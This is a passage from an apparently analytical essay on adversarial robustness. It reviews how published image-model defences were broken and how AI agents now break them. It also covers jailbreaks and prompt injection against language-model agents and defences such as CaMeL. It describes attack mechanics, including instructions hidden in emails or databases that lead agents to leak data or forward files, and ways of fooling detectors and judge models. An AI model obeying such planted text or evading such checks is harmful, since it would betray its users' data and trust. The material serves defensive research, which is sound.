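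Even weak effects on perception could be useful to a manipulator. Elsayed and colleagues imagine someone altering a photograph of a politician before an election to make the person look less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues add that software could produce such images in huge numbers, and a shift too small to matter for one viewer might then matter across a population. Both possibilities are speculative, because the experiments changed only how much a picture looked like, say, a cat or a truck.

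People are much more vulnerable to ordinary deception. They believe false stories and trust the wrong people, as the cult members in FAR.AI's essay did, and deceiving them doesn't require computing a gradient. A machine as robust as a person would therefore be very good at recognising images but could still be talked into doing something disastrous.

The human case supports some meanings of "solved" better than others. It doesn't show that a system can be free of errors within a norm bound, since people misread some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. It gives much better support to the goal of making no errors on inputs that a person would judge easily. People meet that goal almost by definition, because their judgement sets the standard, but it still matters that a physical system of limited size can make those judgements at all. The human case also suggests that preventing catastrophes doesn't require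 every individual to be impossible to deceive. Societies use rules such as requiring a second signature to limit the damage when a bank clerk is deceived. Elsayed and colleagues proposed a similar alternative, building secure systems from parts that are not robust.

To reproduce what is valuable in human vision, a breakthrough would have to make a network classify pictures as people do, whatever changes an attacker makes, large or small. This would have to hold even when attackers know the network far better than anyone knows a brain.

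## Re-tests of past defences, and how a real breakthrough could be recognised

Someone who claims a breakthrough in robustness will probably present a model that scores well under attack. Many earlier defences also scored well. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well AI agents can break defences, counts more than thirty that passed peer review before other researchers showed that they didn't work. A good score from a defence's own designers is therefore weak evidence.

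### Two rounds of re-testing

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested all nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no proof. They broke six completely and one partly. The two they did not break were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a close variant of it.

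Researchers then began to test their own defences harder, and the share of defence papers that reported adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to cover a wide range of ideas, and broke them all. Most were no more robust than the same kind of model without the defence. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth didn't reply.

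The results are more persuasive because neither group reported only its successes. But thirteen failures out of thirteen don't prove that every such defence fails. If a fifth of published defences were sound, a random sample of thirteen would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Some results have held up under re-testing. On the public leaderboard, which uses much stronger attacks than the original tests, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores less than two percentage points below its original robust accuracy.

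Language models have the same problem. In 2025, researchers from several AI laboratories found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the recent language-model defences they tested. Robustness is harder to measure here, though, because there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write.

### Hidden gradients

All seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors. The standard attack then failed and the defence scored highly, but the images that would fool it still existed.

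One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the row the same, so an attacker can't use the gradient to work out which way to change the pixel. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as normal but calculated the gradient as if the row changed smoothly. Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit on pixel changes, their attack reduced accuracy from the reported 50% to zero.

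The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The model had trained against an attack that was too weak to find its errors, so it never learned to correct them.

Randomness can also hide the gradient. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers said that attacking a larger set of the random variations was "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged the gradient over many random draws reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

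By 2020 the fault was well known, and one group hid the gradient on purpose. In their network, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues got a usable gradient by averaging over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. For a version with adversarial training, the group had reported 50.0% robust accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

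Some defences failed for reasons other than hidden gradients. One of the thirteen was a detector that added noise to an image and checked whether the network's scores changed in an unusual way. Standard attacks produce images that the network misclassifies either with abnormally high confidence or by a narrow margin, and the detector flagged both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and then made sure the scores still matched when noise was added. The resulting images fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of them. Its designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

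Tramèr and colleagues used only techniques that others had already published, but no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. They had to work out how each defence could fail, which most of the designers had not done thoroughly enough.

### A promising defence based on human vision

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence that appeared to rival the best adversarially trained models without training on any attacked images. The defence imitates the constant movements of the human eye by giving a network each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

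Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the network's inner layers. When an attack changes the final layer's output from "dog" to "car", most earlier layers still respond as they would to a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax, which adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers. An attack that completely changes one layer's prediction should then have very little effect on the combined result.

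They tested the defence with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard. Robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best models on the leaderboard. But the CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 test images, so the true accuracy behind the 78% figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 84%.

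Fort and Lakshminarayanan's images were perhaps more convincing than their robustness scores. When they altered an image to raise their network's score for a class, the result looked like that class to a person, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. They proposed that a model will also be robust if the attacks on it usually make sense to people.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and attacked it at the usual limit of 8/255. They added one improvement to the attack at a time:

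| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further standard adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from avoiding CrossMax, which hid the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, attacked that easier copy, and used the resulting images against the real defence. They couldn't test the versions with the highest reported scores because those models weren't public.

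An existing check would have shown that the evaluation was weak. It replaces the network's last layer with one built so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack on the modified network. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the one used on this defence succeeded only 60% of the time.

The meaningful-looking pictures are poor evidence of robustness. Although robust networks often produce them, fragile ones can too, as was already clear from ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from 2020. So a network can strikingly resemble human vision in this way and still be easy to attack.

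### The attack needed checking too

The first version of the re-test, from November 2024, wrongly reported that the defence had almost no robustness. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change a pixel value by up to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the total change could reach 160/255, which is enough noise to obscure the picture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected figures.

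Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper limit and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than the re-test found, but less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

He argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count because they also change what people see. A lecture audience agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. But the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of answers. If such images are about as common here as in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which found 7%, they explain very little of a 50-point fall.

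### What a credible test includes

A credible test starts with an explicit threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues let designers keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the model's answers. Fresh random numbers for each image meet this standard, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out and subtract it.

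The attacks must be adaptive, and the attackers should design them after the defence is final. If the designers then repair the defence, the attackers need to start again with the new version. Making an attack slower is not enough unless real attackers would lack the resources to carry it out. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

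Some simple checks can show that an attack isn't working properly:

- Larger perturbations should succeed more often, and very large ones should always succeed. If every pixel value can change by half the full scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess.
- An attack that takes many steps along the gradient should beat one that takes a single step.
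- Attacks that use the gradient should beat random changes and attacks prepared on a different network. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own results.

These checks can reveal a bad test, but passing them doesn't show that a model is robust. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on pictures of clothing and found that attacks progressed in much the same way on networks with substantially different robust accuracy. Given the bug in the 2024 re-test, another precaution is to save the attacked images with one program and use a separate one to check their size and run them through the original defence, as Zhang and colleagues did.

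To re-test a defence, other people also need its code and trained model. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 211 papers with public code for their benchmark but could run the defences from only 46, mostly because the others needed outdated software or lacked instructions.

Even when working code is available, independent researchers have little reason to attack any particular defence. Breaking a single defence doesn't normally count as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. A defence may therefore survive for years because nobody has seriously tried to break it. A prize like the one in the bird-or-bicycle contest would help, especially if it also paid people for serious attempts that failed.

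Attackers need time to understand a defence before they can design good attacks on it. The first re-test of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence came only three months after their paper. But we can learn little from how long a defence has survived unless we also know how many skilled people were attacking it.

### Why surviving attacks is weaker than a proof

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, while certified accuracy is a lower limit.

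A certificate is much better evidence than measured accuracy for the specific claim it proves, but Carlini and colleagues note that it usually covers only the particular images checked. It also does not cover attacks outside the threat model. Whether a model with modest certified accuracy is more useful against real attackers than one with high measured accuracy depends on what those attackers can do.

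### AI agents as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own analysis. AI agents have since started to do some of that analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for each of 51 real-world implementations of defences, and for 24 simplified versions written as exercises. The agents had to alter images to fool each defence. A program can easily score these attacks by running the defence on the images and counting the errors.

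In March 2025, the best agent on the real-world code broke 21% of the defences, and the best on the exercises broke 75%. In the conference version later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several agents and broke 37% and 87% respectively. Some of these defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper didn't help it much. The newest models listed in the published logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, are o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so current agents may well do better.

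If agents become reliable, they could attack every new defence within days, including those no human expert would bother with. Designers could also use them to test defences before publication. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is sound unless agents break most of the defences that can be broken. Suppose one new defence in ten is sound and the agents break 37% of the rest. A defence that survives then has only about a 15% chance of being sound. If the agents broke 95% of the rest, the chance would be about 69%.

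To count as a breakthrough, a defence would have to come with a proof of robustness, or stay close to its claimed accuracy for years while well-rewarded independent attackers, human and AI, try to break it with full access to the model and its code.

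## Language-model systems in use: training the model and containing its failures

People who re-test image defences at least agree on what counts as a failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers lost this advantage when they turned to language models. They think the problem has become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress. Two of the four researchers who wrote the paper work at Anthropic, which develops language models.

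### Why language models made the problem harder

It is harder to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded than whether an attack on an image classifier has, since the classifier only has to give the wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people struggle to judge it, because someone without expert knowledge can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

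There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may do, because a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original input. The model should never produce certain outputs, whatever the prompt, so an attack can use any text. Some successes give the attacker nothing new, such as getting the model to repeat a harmful passage they pasted in. Attackers who have the model's weights can also retrain it or remove parts of it.

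Finding the strongest attack is also harder for language models than for image models. An attacker can change an image in tiny steps that follow the gradient, but text consists of separate tokens, and no formula measures harm. Researchers therefore optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. The resulting prompts are often gibberish, and skilled people still find better attacks than programs do. This makes defense harder, because adversarial training needs a program that can generate many strong attacks. Developers of language models mostly train against attacks that somebody has already found.

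Researchers usually ask a second language model to judge whether an attack worked. Many of these judges count any reply except a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and attackers can also fool them. If a defence contains a filter similar to the judge, the two will miss the same attacks and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. A good test also has to measure whether the model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe. Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers can't be sure of reproducing a result.

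Prompt injection is better defined in that an attack has a clear criterion for success, such as whether the assistant sent the email the attacker wanted. But the attacker can still write anything, and a realistic test needs a simulated office or bank for the assistant to work in.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem study small, formal versions of it, like the one the norm bound once provided for images. One such version could let the attacker add only a fixed number of words before a request. Rando and colleagues admit that even these versions may be very hard.

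### Is it easier to forbid an output?

Rando and colleagues also present the case against their own position. Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. An image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, so it must classify every input correctly. A language model should never explain how to build a bomb, so it can refuse in every context.

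They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones. This argument is strong when the danger lies in information, because students and engineers have good reasons to ask the harmless questions. It is much weaker when the danger lies in a single action. A transfer of money to a stranger, for example, is one recognisable event, and a few lines of ordinary code can block it without analysing the conversation that led to it.

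Another objection is that developers are already making progress, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this is generally true of typical attacks but say that worst-case robustness has barely improved. FAR.AI's leaderboard is more encouraging than their view suggests, since two of the four models withstood its search for universal jailbreaks, though the search used only published techniques.

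A company might also reduce the number of failures with several layers of defence, some of them secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but object that secrecy and complexity keep outsiders from testing the system properly. They add that other fields of security have suffered serious breaches after shutting out independent researchers.

### Training the model to resist

A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls this the "original sin" behind prompt injection. He named prompt injection after an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form that expects a name and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. According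 to Willison, there is no known reliable way to separate instructions from data in a language model.

Developers can train a model to behave as if the two were separate. They rank the developer and the user above any web page or document as sources of instructions, and fine-tune the model to ignore orders from the lower ranks. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, succeeded 4.24% of the time on the easiest tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. Fine-tuning on good example replies reduced this to 0.91%, and further training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced it to zero. The protection did not make the model less useful, as the share of tasks it completed under attack rose from about 25% to 28%.

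That is encouraging, but the original model failed three quarters of its tasks, and a model that can't follow its user's instructions may not be able to follow an attacker's either. This kind of training also teaches the model about particular attacks, and its effect on other attacks is hard to predict.

Some developers train on the model's internal activity instead. Unlike words, the numbers inside the network can be changed by tiny amounts, so a training program can perturb them to provoke bad behaviour and then teach the model to behave well anyway, without having to find a prompt that would produce the same perturbation. Other methods look for directions in the model's internal activity that predict a harmful reply, and interrupt the model when its activity moves along one of them. This might generalize better than training on known prompts, because many different jailbreaks could lead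 to similar internal activity.

Rando and colleagues are sceptical of using a model's internal activity to detect attacks, because attackers learned to evade similar detectors for image models. They cite work in which attackers have already defeated some of the language-model versions. Letting a model reason for longer can add to the protection from training, but none of these methods guarantees protection.

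### Reminders and filters

A developer who can't retrain a model can change the text it receives. The simplest method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the attacker's text doesn't come last. Another, called spotlighting, marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. A more elaborate method uses a second model to read each document first and delete anything that looks like an instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that these methods fit easily into existing products but still depend on what some model has learned.

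Researchers have tested the simpler defences on AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat. An agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as email, has to complete 97 ordinary tasks, and the tester plants instructions in the material it reads. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, reports that attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 28.3% of the time on average, ranging from 5.8% in the office to 64.8% in the workplace chat. Repeating the user's request roughly halved the average, to 14.4%. With spotlighting, the average was 30.8%, which is no improvement.

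These rates vary greatly with the model and the attack. In *Kairos*, 27.8% of attacks on the undefended agent in the simulated bank succeeded. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports 4.3% for an agent based on a DeepSeek model, tested in the same bank with four ready-made families of attack. Adding warnings to the prompt reduced this to 1.9%. But an attacker who studied the particular agent would probably succeed more often than these ready-made attacks, as adaptive attackers did against the image defences.

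An attack success rate of zero can also be misleading. In *The Same Zero*, a filter limiting which tools the agent could use stopped every attack, but it also cut the agent's task completion from 86.6% to 25.0%. The study also found 11 harmful tool calls that the benchmark's checks had missed. The paper's main point is that two defences with the same score can offer very different guarantees, because one may make an attack impossible while the other has only not yet been tested against an attack that would defeat it.

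Detectors also face attackers who choose what to send. Willison says that catching 99% of attacks would be a failing grade in software security. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts against such a detector, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one got through. Real attempts aren't independent, but a patient attacker can keep the ones that work. The cryptographic theorem on filters suggests that better engineering won't fully solve this problem, since no efficient filter outside the model can separate harmful from harmless prompts in general.

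### A plan that the attacker can't change

The alternative is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to limit the damage they can do. Willison proposed a simple version in 2023 with two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore reaches only the model that can't carry it out.

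In 2025 Debenedetti and other researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. They observed that the quarantined model still supplies facts, such as the address where a document should go. If an attacker controls that address, the privileged model will carry out a sensible plan but send the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL adds an ordinary program, called an interpreter, which runs the plan and keeps track of where every piece of data came from. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

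1. The privileged model reads only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags its text as untrusted. The privileged model never sees it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address, and tags it as untrusted because it came from the email.
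4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule for the email tool. If the recipient is someone the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden order to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The program from the first step has no instruction that forwards an inbox, and nobody can add one after it has started. The attacker can at most make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The tag then triggers the rule, and the system asks the user about the unfamiliar recipient.

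The tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Each tag records the sources of a piece of data and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A calendar event might be readable only by its invitees, and its description trusted only if the user wrote it. The rules are short functions that allow or refuse one use of a tool. For example, the rule for changing a bank password allows the change only if the new password came from the user. That rule addresses a real weakness, because all three attacks that got past the most successful practical defence in *The Same Zero* changed a password.

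CaMeL's guarantee holds however long or clever the attacker's text is, which is an advantage over any defence that works only against attacks within a set limit. It doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The digital signatures of Garg and colleagues, like CaMeL, rely on where an input came from, which an attacker can't change by rewording the input. A developer can add CaMeL to a commercial model without access to its weights.

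### What the protection costs

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put the share of tasks completed at 67%.

Several teams have since run CaMeL themselves, and most found a much larger performance penalty. Their reports are *Kairos*, *CaMeLoT*, *SecureClaw* (2026), *TraceGrant* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

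| Report | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Tasks that CaMeL completed |
|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0% (0 of 629) | 29.9% (29 of 97) |
| *TraceGrant* | 1.48% | about 75% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | not compared here | 37.5% (18 of 48) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | no attacks | 50.5% (49 of 97) |

The teams used different models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Most teams were also promoting their own systems and had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. But the security figures agree well, and in four of the five reports CaMeL completed about half of the tasks or fewer. The undefended agent in *Kairos* completed 87.0%.

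Nikolaou and colleagues' results help explain the losses. Their agent, which used Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 48 of the 97 tasks. In 22 of these, the privileged model wrote a plan that didn't do what the user wanted, and a better model would probably fix many of them. CaMeL's rules blocked most of the other 26. *The LLMbda Calculus* also provides evidence that the rules make CaMeL less useful, because CaMeL was about as useful as a comparable agent until the researchers switched its rules on.

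The email example shows why the rules block so much. If Bob is a new contact, his real address gets the same tag as the stranger's, since both came from an email. The interpreter can't distinguish the right address from the wrong one, so it has to stop or ask the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes another team's remark that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". That team suggests asking the user to confirm those flows.

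CaMeL's designers warn that people who are constantly asked to approve actions may start to approve everything. Willison mentions a security expert who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Someone also has to write and update the rules, and Willison says he finds such rules hard to get right, even after two decades of working in software security.

Some designs reduce the trade-off. *The LLMbda Calculus* lets a programmer approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance, which makes many tasks possible again with a measured loss of security. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that let an agent work freely with untrusted text and block only certain dangerous actions. The defence in *Kairos* let through 1.3% of attacks and completed 84.6% of tasks, although no independent team has yet reported attacking it with full knowledge of how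 it works.

CaMeL also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. The extra computation matters less than the lost tasks, because the price of computation tends to fall.

Adopting only part of CaMeL can lose its benefit altogether. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that type commands into a computer, and borrowed only CaMeL's idea of a fixed rule for dangerous commands, without its interpreter or its two models. Attacks succeeded about as often as before, and only a defence inside the model helped measurably in that test. The result suggests that a few rules taken from CaMeL won't make an ordinary agent safe, though it isn't evidence against the full system.

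### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL protects actions much better than it protects beliefs. If a user asks for a summary of a report that contains lies, the summary will contain them too. An attacker can also target the user directly. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden line telling the reader to forward a file to an outside address. The assistant can't forward the file, but it may repeat the line in its summary, and the user may then obey it. Tallam and Miller propose scanning every answer for suspicious content, which brings back a detector that attackers can try to fool.

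*From Models to Services* (2026) describes a better remedy for some questions. The system, RobustRAG, has a model answer a question from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. In the simplest version, if eight of ten documents lead to the same answer, an attacker who controls the other two can't change the majority. This resembles the vote over noisy copies in randomized smoothing and gives a similar kind of proof. But it works only when several independent sources cover the same fact, and a user's inbox usually contains just one email about a given meeting.

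CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, so if a user pastes in a stranger's prompt, the stranger determines the plan. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program repeats a harmless web request once for every unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number, even though the program has broken no rule. Tallam and Miller list similar leaks through error messages and timing. Ordinary software security has remedies for all of these problems, though some slow the system down.

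The rules also look at one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident report closed or passed on before the agent finishes its work. A check at each step can't express this requirement, because the violation is a missing action. Their extension translates the plan into a small mathematical model and checks every path through it before the agent acts. It caught all seven faulty plans they wrote to test it, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose faults that CaMeL's rules can't express, so the comparison illustrates the gap but doesn't measure how often it matters.

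The most basic limit is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. A user might reasonably say "do whatever this email from my boss asks". The right actions then depend on untrusted text, which the privileged model is not allowed to read. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers who accept this limit and propose designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for security.

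### Agents that look at screens and agents that talk to each other

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that the situations an agent meets when it operates a computer as a person does are more predictable than they seem, even though every click depends on what is on the screen. Their privileged model plans for these situations by writing one long program with a branch for each one that might come up, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies.

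These plans averaged about 41 tool uses and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of alternatives that a given run didn't need. On OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that can look at the screen freely. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, probably because a careful plan helped them.

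An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan but can steer the agent into an existing one. An advertisement might imitate a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it and arrives at the attacker's website. Rules about tools are little help, because the same click could accept a cookie or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm the first one's answer. They then designed attacks on both checks, one of which made small changes to the pixels of an advertisement. Adversarial examples, which began with the panda, therefore remain a problem for a system built to avoid depending on a robust model. The fixed plan limits the damage they can do, but the agent still has to interpret the screen correctly.

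Agents that delegate work to one another create a different problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. One agent read the database, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database couldn't change the plans of the first two. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

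Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source of data has this weakness, even if each agent is secure by itself. Their fix gives the agents one channel for trusted instructions and a separate one for data, and keeps the tags attached to the data as it moves.

On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the repair. The researchers already knew how to break the system with separate CaMeLs, so the benchmark's ready-made attacks mostly missed a known weakness. The repaired system completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved. That gives some hope that the large drop in completed tasks CaMeL causes on AgentDojo is partly temporary, although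 these experiments ran without rules about tools, which caused most of the refusals elsewhere.

### Managing risk without a robust model

CaMeL illustrates a more general argument. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) claim that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are rare and cheaper precautions exist.

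They compare an ordinary model of accuracy *A* with a robust model whose accuracy is lower by *z*. Attackers supply a share *p* of the inputs. An ordinary mistake costs *cₙ* and a successful attack costs *cₐ*. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model makes mistakes equally often on attacked and ordinary inputs, then the two cost the same when

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

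When both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to *z* = *Ap*. A company whose model is 95% accurate, and which expects 1% of its inputs to be attacks, should switch to a robust model only if that model is at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues add that robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which further weakens the case for it.

The answer depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the company should accept about the same loss of accuracy when only one input in 10,000 is an attack. Raff and colleagues recognise this and give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may disappear abroad. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, whereas an attacker will repeat an attack that works. But it assumes that robust models resist attacks far better than they do, which makes them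 look more attractive than they are.

The cheaper precautions are mostly ordinary good practice:

- A company can require a credit card or other proof of identity before anyone may use the model, so that attackers can't experiment for free.
- Rules written by people can check the model's decisions, provided that the rules are hard to get around.
- Regular retraining limits how long an attack keeps working.
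- Experts can check a random sample of the model's decisions, which also gives the company an estimate of how many attacks it faces.

Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known attacks that others had described as realistic. In several, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal. Someone who can secretly alter a patient's hospital scans, for instance, could more easily alter the patient's written record. They found that robust models mattered most when thieves had already stolen a company's data, or when the company had to release its model to the public. Their clearest example is antivirus software, which anyone can buy and study at home. Attackers found ordinary pieces of text that made the software accept malicious files.

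An assistant that reads email is more like antivirus software than like a private company's loan model, because attackers can open an account and practise on the same assistant. They then only need to send the victim a message. Requiring a credit card won't stop them, because they reach the victim's assistant through the material it reads, not as customers. Writing such a message takes no special skill, and Rando and colleagues note that handwritten instructions often work. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the OWASP project, which publishes widely used guidance on software security, ranked prompt injection as the most significant risk to agents in 2025. Raff's argument therefore seems right about many classifiers but is less reassuring for makers of general assistants. For them, it mainly supports limiting what the assistant can do.

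CaMeL's designers say prompt injection is not yet solved. But they have shown that an agent can have useful guarantees even when the model inside it is easy to fool, at least for tasks whose steps are clear from the start.

Open-ended tasks require an agent to base its plans and answers on text that an attacker may have written. A breakthrough would have to let the agent do this without letting the attacker decide what the agent does or what its user believes.

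## Forecasts, historical comparisons and whether a breakthrough is needed

Some researchers who study adversarial inputs have forecast whether anyone will solve the problem. These forecasts are the weakest evidence available, because they rest mostly on theorems and experiments that anyone can evaluate directly, and because nobody has a track record of predicting conceptual breakthroughs.

Even ordinary progress is hard to predict. In a contest that began in August 2021, paid forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests by June 2022. They expected 12.7% on a set of mathematics problems, but the best system got 50.3%. They expected 70.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the best model got 66.6%. Robustness was the only one of the four areas where progress was slower than they expected.

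Carlini was also too hopeful. In a talk to AI safety researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he recalls that in 2020 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising steadily enough to reach about 90% within four years. It levelled off instead, although researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in a decade.

### Gleave's probabilities

Gleave gave an unusually explicit forecast in FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. He estimated a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI capable enough to transform the economy), a 45% chance of one afterward, and a 35% chance that there will never be one. These estimates use the essay's low bar for a solution, under which only catastrophes count as failures. They imply a 56% chance of a later solution if transformative AI arrives before the problem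 is solved.

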